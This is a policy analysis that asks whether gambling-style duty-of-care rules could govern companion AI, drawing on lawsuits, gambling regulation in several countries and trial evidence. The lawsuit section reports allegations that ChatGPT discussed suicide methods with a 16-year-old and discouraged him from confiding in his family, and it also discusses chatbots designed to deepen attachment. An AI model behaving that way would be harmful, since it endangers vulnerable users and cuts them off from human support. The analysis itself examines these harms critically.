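# Duty-of-care obligations for companion AI modelled on gambling harm regulation

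## Companion AI, gambling harm and the meaning of a duty of care

Companion AI is conversational AI that a company designs, or a person uses, for a sustained social or emotional relationship. Some people talk to the same character every evening for months, while others come to treat a general chatbot as a friend. Since 2024, several families have sued providers, alleging that the conversations contributed to a death, and lawmakers have begun to write rules for these services.

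Gambling regulation is one possible model for those rules. In several countries, a licensed gambling company, or operator, must watch for signs that a customer is coming to harm, step in when it sees them, and in some cases stop earning money from that customer. People often call this a duty of care. Lawyers also use the phrase for a different duty, which a harmed person can enforce in court.

### Dedicated apps and general assistants

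In *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026) define companion chatbots as conversational agents designed for sustained social interaction, typically with a persistent persona. Replika, Chai, Nomi and Character.AI fit this definition. Their developers take a large language model (a system trained on huge amounts of text to generate text) and retrain it, or give it standing instructions, so that it maintains a consistent character that expresses affection and remembers personal details. Many apps add a customisable avatar, some allow romantic or sexual interaction, and some send unprompted messages.

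Developers build general assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini for a wide range of tasks, and company is at most one of these. But people increasingly use them for company, and Fraser and colleagues note that users often come for a practical reason and grow attached slowly. The same assistant can therefore be a companion to one person and a spreadsheet helper to another, and its provider could tell which only from how each person uses it.

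The two best-known American statutes define companion AI differently. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, California's definition depends mostly on what a system can do. It covers AI that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, with exceptions for uses such as customer service. New York's definition depends on design, covering AI that simulates a sustained relationship by retaining information from earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. Baker McKenzie reads New York's definition as the narrower one. A general assistant could meet California's definition through its abilities alone, while its status in New York would depend on its particular features. The wider definition seems the safer starting point for a duty of care, since one of the two deaths that did most to bring the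 subject to lawmakers' attention involved a dedicated app and the other a general assistant.

None of this makes companion AI harmful in itself. Fraser and colleagues find little support for the view that users are socially deficient. Loneliness is neither necessary nor sufficient for intense use, and most users know that they are not talking to a person. Many draw on the chatbot alongside human relationships, for instance after a loss. A duty of care would have to work for these people too.

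### How providers earn money

Providers' main sources of income are subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. Few publish how much comes from each. Character.AI is an exception because it filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026, and its chief executive, Colin Adams, gave the court a sworn account of its finances.

*Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Character.ai's monthly subscription revenue rose from about $0.6 million in January 2024 to $2.8 million in August 2026. Monthly advertising revenue, which began in mid-2025, rose from about $0.5 million that July to about $2.5 million in August 2026. The company added in-app purchases in early 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which relays reporting by the news site 404 Media. Subscriptions and advertising account for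 all of the company's $5.3 million in revenue for August 2026, so either purchases earned very little or the company counted them under one of those headings.

Adams also said the company had about 12 million active monthly users, who spent an average of about 120 minutes a day on the service. Rijo notes that the declaration doesn't specify whether these figures date from before or after the company barred under-18s from open-ended chats, a process that began in October 2025. Taken at face value, they imply income of about 44 cents per user per month, for about 60 hours of conversation. Computing alone cost roughly $7 million a month over the first eight months of 2026, based on Bot Mutiny's total. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

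Each source of income gives a provider a different reason to care how much people use the service. A subscriber pays the same fee for ten minutes a day as for ten hours, and the ten hours cost the provider more in computing, though a heavy user may be less likely to cancel. Advertising income rises with the time people spend in the app. Income from purchases depends on the user wanting one more thing, and the provider can choose when to offer it. The connection is more direct in gambling, where the usual measure of an operator's income, gross gaming revenue, is stakes minus prizes paid out, which is the amount its customers lose.

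### Gambling harm and the Problem Gambling Severity Index

Gambling harm is damage to a person's health, finances, relationships or work caused by gambling. It can affect the gambler or other people, such as a partner who loses shared savings. It is broader than gambling disorder, which is a clinical diagnosis. Someone who misses a month's rent after a single weekend of losses has suffered gambling harm but may be far from meeting the criteria for the disorder.

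Researchers most often measure the problem with the Problem Gambling Severity Index, or PGSI, which Jackie Ferris and Harold Wynne published in Canada in 2001. It has nine questions, all about the past 12 months. They ask whether the person has:

- bet more than they could really afford to lose
- needed to gamble with larger amounts to get the same excitement
- gone back another day to try to win back losses
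- borrowed money or sold something to gamble
- felt that they might have a problem
- had health problems from gambling, including stress or anxiety
- heard criticism of their betting from other people
- had financial problems, or caused them for the household, through gambling
- felt guilty about gambling.

"Never" scores 0, "sometimes" 1, "most of the time" 2 and "almost always" 3, so totals run from 0 to 27. A total of 0 means no problem, 1 or 2 low risk, 3 to 7 moderate risk, and 8 or more problem gambling. A person who sometimes chases losses, sometimes feels guilty and sometimes bets more than they can afford scores 3 and is at moderate risk. If the same person almost always chases losses, almost always feels guilty and bets more than they can afford most of the time, they score 8, which is classed as problem gambling.

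The index is limited because it relies on people answering honestly about themselves. It also mixes behaviour (chasing losses) with consequences (financial problems), so a score is only a loose measure of how much harm someone has suffered. And it leaves out harm to people who don't gamble, such as a partner whose savings account has been emptied.

Operators rarely know a customer's PGSI score. But online customers must register, log in and pay through an account, so the operator has a dated record of every deposit, stake, loss and withdrawal, and of the time and length of each session. A betting shop that takes cash from strangers has almost none of this information. An online operator can use the record to identify markers of harm, such as rising spending or play in the middle of the night. It cannot see the customer's accounts with other operators, and usually has only a rough idea of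 what the customer can afford.

A companion AI provider holds a comparable log of times and durations, plus the text of the conversations, which can be very revealing. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died after using ChatGPT, says the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions. No gambling operator can see this much of a customer's state of mind. Whether providers should read these conversations is a separate and difficult question.

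### Two senses of "duty of care"

In negligence law, a company owes a duty of care to particular people, who can sue for damages if they are harmed because the company breached it. After a death, the family can usually sue instead. The claimant must prove that the company owed them a duty of reasonable care, that it breached that duty, that the breach caused the injury, and that the law compensates that kind of injury. Causation is likely to be the hardest element to prove in a companion AI case, because people who come to serious harm often had other troubles. American plaintiffs usually combine negligence with product liability, as Baker McKenzie describes, arguing that the chatbot was defectively designed or that the company failed to warn about its dangers.

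A regulator enforces a duty of care imposed by a licence or statute. It must show that the company did not do what the rule required, but it does not need to find an injured person. It can then fine the company or, where there is a licence, suspend or revoke it.

Suppose a gambling operator's licence requires it to contact any customer whose night-time deposits suddenly triple. One customer's deposits triple and the operator doesn't contact them, but they win a few hundred pounds and close the account. The regulator can fine the operator for breaching its licence, but the customer has no claim in negligence because they lost nothing.

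A regulator can act on a pattern across thousands of accounts before anyone is seriously harmed, while a negligence claim comes after the harm and depends on a family having the evidence and stamina to bring it. But damages go to the person who was harmed, while a regulator's fine generally does not. Legislators can combine the two approaches by letting individuals sue when a company breaches a statute.

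American providers of companion AI do not need anything like a gambling licence, and the closest thing to a regulator is often a state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight attorneys general announcing coordinated but separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, alongside five new complaints from private plaintiffs. An attorney general who sues is asking a court to judge past conduct, whereas a gambling regulator can set conditions in advance and check every year whether operators meet them.

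Some legal scholars want a duty broader than anything in gambling law. Fraser and colleagues argue that providers should owe a general, open-ended duty of care, because they think narrow risk-management procedures miss the power a company gains over people who are attached to its product. Hong Wu, a legal scholar at Oxford, proposes a "relational duty of care" under EU law in an article abstracted in Legal Theory Blog's *Wu on the Duty of Care for Companion AI* (2026). The duty would arise when a user is in serious need and would fall mainly on the company that runs the application. Wu distinguishes it from the duty a physician owes a patient, and would apply it largely through the open-textured safety standards in existing EU law.

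An open-ended duty is attractive because it can cover harms nobody thought to list, but it is harder to enforce. A regulator can check fairly easily whether a company contacted a customer after a defined event, but it is much harder to judge whether the company took enough care. Providers would also find it hard to know when they had complied.

### The Setzer and Raine cases

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with chatbots on Character.AI. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. She alleged that her son died as a result of extensive and deeply intimate interactions with the chatbots (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). A federal judge let most of her claims go ahead in May 2025, and the parties then settled.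 Harrison Dupré places the settlement in 2025, though the court filing that made it public dates from January 2026. No court gave a final ruling on whether Character.AI owed Setzer a duty of care or breached it.

The company may soon have a new owner. When it filed for bankruptcy, it cited "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). The bankruptcy is weak evidence that lawsuits can put a provider out of business. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that by the company's own account the business was unsustainable even without its legal problems, and the revenue figures support this. A buyer called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for the platform with a bid of over $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*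 (2026). The bankruptcy court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December 2026. Under-18s' accounts will not transfer to the buyer.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who lived in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT during a period of acute distress. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed methods of suicide with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also alleged that OpenAI's monitoring had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm content and that nothing had stopped the conversations. This last allegation is the closest to gambling regulation, where regulators often act against operators that spot markers of harm and do nothing. OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, saying that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help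 more than 100 times.

It is unclear whether the Raine suit has progressed since then. Other families are pressing similar claims in San Francisco, where Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents plaintiffs, filed three more suits against OpenAI in October, including one concerning Mathias Habib. On 1 December KQED described the families as still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible.

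These cases do not establish how common such harm is. Lawsuits come from families who found the conversations, connected them with the death and obtained a lawyer, and their allegations about the cause may turn out to be wrong. Fraser and colleagues call the known incidents "sentinel events", which point to plausible ways serious harm could happen but "do not establish general causality". They also suspect undercounting, because coroners and clinicians rarely record whether someone had been using a chatbot. Providers' large figures do not show how common the harm is either. Fraser and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of use involves suicidal thoughts or intent, which they translate into more than a million conversations a week across some 800 million users. This estimate covers people in distress who were talking to ChatGPT, possibly including many whom the conversation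 helped, and does not measure how many got worse because of it.

Lawmakers deciding what to require in the meantime need to know which gambling duties would reduce harm if applied to companion AI providers, and what drawbacks those duties would have.

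## What gambling operators must do, and how the duty differs between countries

European countries differ on whether gambling operators must look out for their customers. *Gambling legislation on duty of care and limit setting* (Meerkerk, 2022) compared 22 countries for the Dutch gambling regulator. In 11 of them, operators had a legal duty to monitor how customers gamble and to intervene at signs of a problem. Most of the other 11 relied on warnings and on tools that let customers set their own limits. The difference between the two groups is sometimes small. For example, Portuguese operators have a duty of "diligence and care" but no active obligation to investigate, so Meerkerk counted Portugal among the countries without the duty.

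Where the duty exists, operators must generally monitor their customers, investigate and act on any suspicion of harm, and then check whether the action worked. Countries differ in how much of this they write into law and how much they leave to the operator.

### The British code for online operators

In Britain, the main rule for online gambling is Social Responsibility Code Provision 3.4.3, most of which took effect in September 2022. The Gambling Commission's *Customer interaction guidance* (2022) contains all 14 paragraphs of the provision and the regulator's advice on how to follow them.

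Under the general requirements in paragraphs 1 and 2, an operator must have effective systems to identify customers at risk, act to protect them and evaluate the results, and must take the Commission's guidance into account.

Paragraphs 3 to 5 require operators to monitor customers for harm from the time they open an account, using seven categories of indicator that cover money, time, behaviour and what customers tell the operator. Operators must also consider what might make someone vulnerable, such as illness or the loss of a job, though they need not screen every customer for every factor. Under paragraph 6, an operator that buys part of its service from another company remains responsible for the monitoring.

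Paragraphs 7 to 11 require the system to flag risks in time for staff to step in. The response must fit the number and level of the indicators, and can go as far as ending the business relationship. Once an operator has found "strong indicators of harm", it must stop marketing to the customer, block new bonus offers and have automated processes that respond quickly. Staff must review how the automation worked in each customer's case, and customers must be able to contest any automated decision that affects them.

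Paragraphs 12 to 14 require the operator to find out how each action affected the customer's behaviour and whether it needs to do more. The operator must also assess its whole approach, for example by running trials, and be able to show the Commission the results. Paragraph 14 adds a rough numerical check: the number of interactions, as a share of customers, must at least match the published rate of problem gambling for that activity. Suppose the rate for online slots were 2% and an operator had 50,000 slots customers. The Commission would expect at least 1,000 interactions, and an operator with only 50 would need to explain why.

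Operators repeat these steps. Suppose a customer says in a support chat that a recent bereavement is affecting her gambling. The operator should look for other indicators on her account, monitor it closely and make sure she has suitable tools, such as a deposit limit. If her spending keeps rising, the operator must do more. If after that it is still concerned about the time or money she spends, closing the account is one of the actions the guidance lists.

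The code has more legal force than the guidance. In *Lee Paul Gibson v TSE Malta LP (t/a Betfair)* (2025), the Court of Appeal explained that the Gambling Act 2005 makes compliance with the relevant social responsibility provisions a condition of every operating licence. An operator that breaches one of the 14 paragraphs therefore breaches its licence. Operators must take formal guidance, which usually uses the word "should", into account, but they can do something else if they can demonstrate that it achieves the required outcome equally well. They can ignore additional background information.

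The code doesn't define "strong indicator of harm", a term its strictest paragraphs rely on. Each operator defines it in its own processes, and could set the threshold so high that few customers ever reach it. The Commission could object that such a system doesn't meet paragraph 1's requirement to be effective. But it would have to make that case operator by operator, which is harder than pointing to a customer who passed a fixed threshold.

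### Financial risk assessments in Britain

Since February 2025, Britain has also required operators to run a financial vulnerability check when a customer's net deposit exceeds £150 in 30 days, according to Clifford Chance's *UK Court of Appeal confirms no change to duties owed* (2025). Net deposit is the money a customer pays in minus the money they withdraw.

Financial risk assessments go further, but only for the highest spenders. When a customer's spending passes the threshold, the operator asks a credit reference agency, a company that keeps records of borrowing and repayments, for an overall risk rating. According to Rhodes's *Financial risk assessments update* (2026), the operator will also learn whether the customer has defaults, multiple arrears, significant arrears or a debt management plan. It then considers this alongside everything else it knows about the customer and decides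 whether to act, for example by reducing marketing or helping the customer set a deposit limit.

The assessment doesn't cap spending, measure income or estimate how much someone can afford to lose. Helen Rhodes, who directs major policy projects at the Commission, has corrected reports that said otherwise.

A pilot tested whether the agencies could run these assessments without bothering customers. *Financial risk assessments pilot* (Rhodes, 2026) reports that fewer than 3% of active accounts would need an assessment under the proposed final thresholds. The agencies could complete 97% of those without asking the customer for anything, compared with the government's earlier estimate of 80%. The operator might have to ask for documents in the remaining cases, about one active account in 1,000. Some of these cases arose because operators had let customers register with an initial instead of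 a full name.

The pilot also found that high spenders were two to four times as likely as comparable people to have a debt management plan, and two to five times as likely to have defaulted on a debt in the past year. These ratios do not show that most high spenders are in financial trouble. The pilot also could not show that assessments reduce harm, because no operator acted on the results.

On 7 July 2026 the Gambling Commission decided to go ahead with financial risk assessments in stages (*Commission to introduce Financial Risk Assessments in staged approach*, 2026). In stage one, the largest operators will assess customers whose net deposit exceeds £5,000 in 24 hours, or £2,500 for under-25s. Fewer than 0.5% of customers spend at the £5,000 level. In the final stage, the thresholds will fall to £1,000 in 24 hours or £3,000 in 90 days, and to £750 or £2,000 for under-25s. In July the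 Commission did not set a start date for stage one, saying it would first consult the industry.

The stage-one threshold is so high that a customer could deposit and lose £4,000 every evening for a month, £120,000 in total, without triggering an assessment. Under the final 90-day threshold, the same customer would trigger one on the first day. Until that threshold takes effect, only the £150 check and the general duties in Code 3.4.3 would protect them.

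Operators object mainly that they don't know what the Commission wants them to do with the results. Wiggin, a law firm that follows the industry closely, asks in *Financial risk assessments to be introduced in stages* what the Commission means by telling operators to do "more where needed". It adds that different agencies can rate the same customer differently, and that operators will see only a red, amber or green rating. Rhodes's account of the four further data points partly answers the last complaint. But she accepts that operators also need to know how recent and severe a customer's difficulties are, and says the Commission will help the agencies refine their models.

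The Commission has tried to reassure operators by promising not to punish them, in the early stages, for failing to act after an assessment. For now, the new rule will give operators an enforceable duty to check a customer's finances, but not to act on what they find. Their existing duties under Code 3.4.3 still apply, and Wiggin worries that officials will use those to penalise inaction.

Customers dislike handing over financial documents, and some ask why they should face a check for gambling when they can buy a car without one. Rhodes replies that Parliament has long regulated gambling because of the harm it can cause, and that the new system should reduce requests for documents. Operators also fear that customers will leave for unlicensed sites, which Rhodes thinks is less likely if operators respond proportionately. The assessments have not begun, so neither side can yet show that it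 is right.

### Sweden, the Netherlands, Germany and Norway

Sweden sets out the duty of care in statute. Chapter 14, section 1 of the Gambling Act requires operators to take social and health considerations into account, protect players from excessive gambling and help them gamble less when there is reason to. The duty covers every licensed operator, including those that run physical venues, whereas Code 3.4.3 covers only online gambling. Each operator must write an action plan explaining how it will comply.

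The Swedish Gambling Authority's *Guidance Duty of care* sets out some of the detail of the duty. Operators must monitor gambling behaviour, assess the risk to individual players, take measures and follow them up. If a player ignores a message, the operator should try other measures until the player gambles less. But the authority does not specify which measures would be enough in a given case, because this depends on the operator and the player.

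Sweden also has one precise rule, which requires an operator to contact a player who raises a deposit limit or sets one above 10,000 kronor (about €930) a month. Citing a ruling by an appeal court in Jönköping, the authority says that an automatic pop-up, which a player can close without reading, is not enough on its own, even though it could satisfy the rule's wording. The operator must also use a method that lets the player respond, such as email or telephone.

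The Dutch duty is in Article 4a of the Betting and Gaming Act. According to Meerkerk, operators must develop a prevention policy with addiction experts, including people who have had gambling problems. They must also assess the risk of each game, record players' behaviour, and follow a "stepped care" model, in which a mild problem might lead to a pop-up message and a severe one to involuntary exclusion.

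The Dutch regulator tightened the duty in 2024, partly through deposit thresholds, and set up a department to enforce it. Vixio's *Online Operators’ ‘Duty Of Care’ In Legal Spotlight* (2025) describes the first fine, of €734,000, in April 2025. After receiving a tip about one operator's treatment of young customers, the regulator examined the accounts of ten high spenders aged 18 to 23 and found that they had lost large sums in a short time.

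Germany and Norway rely more on numerical limits. German operators must have an automated system for spotting gambling problems early. Players must set a deposit limit of at most €1,000 a month across all operators, and a central register checks every payment against it. Norway has only two licensed companies, both monopolies, and each must cap a customer's losses at 20,000 kroner (about €2,000) a month, so a customer who uses both could lose twice that. The table compares these duties. The German and Norwegian entries describe the law in early 2022, when Germany was still putting its system in place.

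| Country | Who is protected | What operators must monitor | Compulsory action | Who enforces | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain (online) | Customers of most online operators, from the opening of the account | Seven categories of indicator, including spending, time and customer contact | A response that fits the risk; no marketing or new bonuses after strong indicators | Gambling Commission | Gambling Commission |
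| Sweden | Players with any licensed operator | Signs of excessive gambling, which each operator selects | Measures suited to the player; contact when a player raises a deposit limit or sets one above 10,000 kronor a month | Swedish Gambling Authority | Swedish Gambling Authority |
| Netherlands | Players with licensed operators | Gambling behaviour and signals of problems | Stepped care, up to involuntary exclusion | Netherlands Gambling Authority | Meerkerk |
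| Germany | Players with licensed online operators | Early signs of problems, through an automated system; total deposits | Measures against existing problems; refusal of payments above the monthly limit | The federal states' joint gambling authority | Meerkerk |
| Norway | Customers of the two monopoly companies | All legal gambling by each customer | Loss limits without exceptions | The national gambling authority | Meerkerk |

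### Why a licence duty need not let customers sue

In all five countries, a public authority enforces the duty. Countries differ on whether a harmed customer can enforce it too.

In Britain, under section 24(8) of the Gambling Act 2005, failing to comply with a code does not "of itself" make anyone liable to civil proceedings. A customer who can prove that an operator ignored Code 3.4.3 therefore needs another legal basis for a claim, such as negligence or breach of contract. In Austria, by contrast, the one licensed online operator must check whether a player it suspects of excessive gambling can afford to gamble that much. Meerkerk reports that the operator is liable for the damage if it fails to check.

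Vixio describes a December 2023 case in which a court ordered the operator Betsson to return more than €500,000 to a Swedish customer. The judge found that Betsson had known about the customer's gambling problem.

In April 2025 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia rejected a gambler's attempt to recover millions of dollars from the online operator BetMGM. It noted that New Jersey courts have consistently found that casinos have no common-law (judge-made) duty of care towards possible problem gamblers. The New Jersey cases show that customers of a heavily regulated industry may still have no claim in negligence. American families suing companion AI providers will not necessarily lose, however, since they are suing over deaths rather than lost money.

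### Gibson v TSE Malta and the Ashton case

The leading English case on gambling losses concerns Lee Gibson, a landlord who lost about £1.48 million between 2009 and 2019 on Betfair's betting exchange, where customers bet against each other. He sued TSE Malta, which trades as Betfair, arguing that it knew or should have known that he was a problem gambler and should have stopped him.

Gibson's Betfair account had been in deficit since 2012, and he had a personal manager in the company's VIP team. In June 2018, when his losses were around £1 million, Betfair suspended his account because it was not satisfied about where his money came from. It reopened the account after he sent information about house sales and profits. His manager then asked whether he was comfortable with his spending, and Gibson said he was.

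The High Court dismissed Gibson's claim in November 2024. Psychiatrists agreed that he had had a gambling disorder since at least 2015, but the judge found that Betfair neither knew this nor ought to have known. Gibson had hidden the problem, misled Betfair and presented himself as a wealthy man who could afford to lose. The judge also thought it would have been very difficult to identify a problem gambler from data alone.

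The judge then explained why Betfair owed Gibson no duty of care, in reasoning that Wiggin's *High Court confirms Calvert* describes in detail. English courts rarely make one person responsible for another's purely financial loss or require anyone to protect people from their own actions, and Gibson was asking for both. The judge accepted that Gibson's losses were foreseeable, but held that his relationship with Betfair was not close enough to create a duty and that imposing one would not be fair or reasonable. He would have decided differently if Gibson had asked Betfair to bar him or formally restrict his gambling, because Betfair would then have taken on responsibility for him.

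Gibson's contract claim also failed. He argued that Betfair had implicitly promised its customers that it would comply with its licence, but the judge held that the contract worked without that promise. The judge also believed that Gibson would have gambled away at least as much elsewhere, so he would have lost on causation even if Betfair had breached a duty.

On 8 December 2025 the Court of Appeal dismissed Gibson's appeal. It upheld the finding that Betfair neither knew nor should have known about his problem, which was enough to defeat his claim. It declined to consider duty, negligence or causation, saying that these would be better examined "in a factual context in which they actually arise". The court therefore did not decide whether operators owe gamblers a general duty of care, although Clifford Chance wrote that the judgment confirmed they do not. The High Court's ruling on duty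 stands, but without the Court of Appeal's endorsement.

Gibson also argued that breaching a licence condition made every bet void, so Betfair had to return his stakes. The judges did not need to address this argument, but they disagreed with it. If bets were void, customers who had won could lose their winnings, and any losing customer could demand a refund over a breach that had nothing to do with them.

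Luke Ashton, another Betfair customer, died by suicide in April 2021. In a case that came before the High Court in 2026, his family alleged that Betfair had encouraged him to bet, made his gambling disorder worse and caused or contributed to his death (Claims Journal, *UK’s Betfair Fighting Landmark Lawsuit on Duty of Care to Gamblers*, 2026). Betfair denied this. Because the claim was about psychiatric injury and death, the family did not face the usual objection to claims for purely financial loss.

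They lost in November 2026, but the judge held that an operator can owe a duty to prevent psychiatric injury when that injury is foreseeable, according to Andrews (2026) in *High Court gives important judgment on gambling operators’ duty of care*. This is likely only if the operator knows that the customer has a diagnosed gambling disorder, or if the customer's behaviour is so extreme that it shows a total lack of control. The evidence did not establish that Ashton had a gambling disorder. Andrews writes for the barristers' chambers that helped to defend Betfair. Bethan Lloyd, a partner at Wiggin, interprets the ruling similarly. She told Evans (2026), in *Ashton suicide ruling narrows route to negligence claims against gambling operators*, that it matters mainly for its narrow view of what an operator can be held to have known.

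The family had also argued that the licence rules should determine what Betfair owed Ashton in negligence. The judge rejected this, partly because the regulator deals with a much wider range of harm than negligence law does. He also thought the rules were too imprecise to apply in a civil claim, and warned courts against taking over the regulator's role.

Both cases concern events before Code 3.4.3 took effect. Gibson's lawyers had to rely on an earlier rule that the trial judge considered relatively undemanding. The Court of Appeal noted that whether data analysis can identify problem gamblers today is a different issue. Operators now have to collect more evidence of harm, so a future claimant may find it easier to prove what the operator knew.

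Companion AI users may find it easier than gamblers to prove that a company knew about their problem. Gibson lost largely because he hid his gambling problem from Betfair, whereas people often tell a companion how they feel. If the Raine family proved their claim that OpenAI's monitoring had flagged Adam's messages, the company would struggle to argue, as Betfair did, that it had no way of knowing.

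### Open duties and numerical rules

Legislators can write an open duty, such as the Swedish requirement to protect players from excessive gambling, or a numerical rule, such as the German deposit limit. The countries above combine the two to different degrees.

Sweden's open duty already covers any new kind of game that operators introduce. But until a regulator challenges them, operators decide much of what such a duty means, and they have a financial interest in deciding that few customers are at risk. Enforcement can correct this, but only after customers have lost money, as the ten young Dutch gamblers had. Enforcement can also seem unfair to operators. Videoslots has appealed a €1.1 million fine from the Swedish regulator and questions whether the regulator's expectations are proportionate.

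Imprecise rules can also hurt customers in court. The judge in Ashton would not use the licence rules in a negligence claim, partly because they were imprecise. More precise rules might have overcome that objection, but section 24(8) would still have been an obstacle to a claim based only on a breach of the rules.

Numerical rules are easier to follow and to enforce, but they can miss people who are being harmed. Someone on a low income can suffer serious harm well below £5,000 a day. Customers can also spread their gambling among several companies, which is why the German limit covers all operators together. Operators can also comply without helping anyone, as happened with the Swedish pop-ups. Similarly, an operator could reach the number of interactions expected in the British check by sending messages that nobody reads.

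The Commission is trying to combine the two approaches in its financial risk assessments, with a fixed threshold for checking a customer's finances and an open-ended duty to respond. Rhodes describes a "fine balance" between giving clear expectations and being overly prescriptive. Operators' complaints suggest that the duty to respond will cause most of the difficulty, because operators can't tell in advance which responses the Commission will accept.

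Sweden's rule on deposit limits offers a better model. It sets a threshold at which the operator must contact the player in a way that the player can answer. The operator can choose between an email and a phone call, but it can't comply by sending a message that nobody has to read. A companion AI rule could likewise define an event that obliges the provider to act and set a minimum standard for the action. The difficult part would be choosing the event, because companion AI has no obvious equivalent of a deposit.

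## Checking whether companion AI harm resembles gambling harm

A regulator needs some reason to believe that companion AI harms people in roughly the way gambling does before choosing an event that obliges a provider to act. If the harm arises differently, a rule copied from gambling could miss it.

### The argument in five premises

The case for borrowing the duty of care rests on five premises:

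1. Repeated use of companion AI harms some users.
2. The provider can recognise those users.
3. The provider can do something that reduces the harm.
4. The provider gains from their continued use.
5. Acting does more good than harm.

If all five premises hold, the provider earns money from harm it could detect and reduce at an acceptable cost. Some premises matter more than others. A provider that earned nothing from its harmed users might still owe them help, but it would have no revenue from them to limit.

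Each premise needs different evidence. To show that providers can recognise harmed users, researchers would have to compare usage logs with an independent measure of harm, such as a clinical interview, and count missed cases and false alarms. To show that providers can help, they would have to randomly assign flagged users to an intervention or no intervention, then track their health as well as their use. Working out whether the provider gains would require separate revenue and computing costs for light and heavy users, but Character.AI's bankruptcy papers give only totals. The balance of good and harm depends on how many people an intervention would help and how many it would upset or drive to a less careful service.

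All of this presupposes that repeated use harms some people, which is harder to establish than the lawsuits might suggest.

### What the trials found

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which researchers from OpenAI and MIT asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

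Participants who talked to the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier and socialised less, even after the researchers controlled for their starting scores. The regression coefficients for daily time were 0.03 for loneliness (on a scale of 1 to 4) and −0.05 for socialising (0 to 5). Longer use was also associated with more emotional dependence on the chatbot (0.10) and more problematic use (0.04).

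Participants chose how long to talk, so the trial cannot show that long conversations caused the loneliness. Someone whose relationship broke down in the second week might have talked more and felt lonelier because of the breakup. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, and so did socialising, but the researchers say holidays or the season could explain both changes.

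Use was also light. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes. Character.AI says its active users spend about two hours a day on the service, so the trial provides little evidence about the people a duty of care would mainly concern.

The randomised comparisons are more reliable. For the same amount of use, people assigned to personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than people who chose their own topics. A regulator therefore can't assume that a design that reduces dependence will also reduce loneliness.

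In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of a chatbot's personality. They adjusted the internal workings of a language model to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation.

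At first, participants rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Attachment did not fade in the same way. People with the warmer versions felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Sadness increased over the month, mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues compare this with research on addiction, including gambling, in which people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less.

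About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Some would have shown this pattern by chance, because the researchers sorted everyone into one of four combinations of wanting and liking. Comparing versions of the AI is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a warmer version instead of a colder one, one additional person showed the pattern. The figure was one in 11 when the researchers compared emotional conversations with a warmer version against political conversations with a colder one.

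The warmer versions had no detectable effect on emotional health. The estimated difference was zero, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.05 standard deviations either way (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ). People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Comparison with the single-conversation group suggests that the political conversations may have helped, rather than that the emotional ones did harm.

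Both trials compared one kind of chatbot with another. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared a companion chatbot with word games. It assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day on one or the other for three weeks, using Replika as the chatbot, and 155 finished. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how participants thought the activity affected their relationships. The Replika group reported a stronger desire for company after one and two weeks, but not after three. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect.

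The clearest evidence of benefit is for short-term loneliness. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or using a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. People said they felt heard. In another study, daily texting with an AI companion helped less than daily texting with a human peer, although the human pairs had briefly met first. In a six-week study, students assigned a wellness companion reported better wellbeing than students who were not.

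These averages don't refute the premise, which concerns only some users. Suppose companion AI made 2% of users worse off by one standard deviation, a serious decline, and left everyone else unchanged. The average would fall by 0.02 standard deviations, well within the margin of error in Kirk and colleagues' trial. To detect harm to such a small group, researchers would need a much larger trial or participants who were already at risk. An ethics committee would be unlikely to let them assign distressed teenagers to hours of daily chatbot use, but asking people who already use a companion heavily to cut down for a month would be easier to justify.

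### Heavy use over a longer period

Surveys can reach heavier users, but they don't easily separate cause from effect. *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?* cites a study of Danish high school students in which those who had friend-like conversations with chatbots were lonelier than non-users. The chatbots may have made them lonelier, or lonely students may have sought out chatbots.

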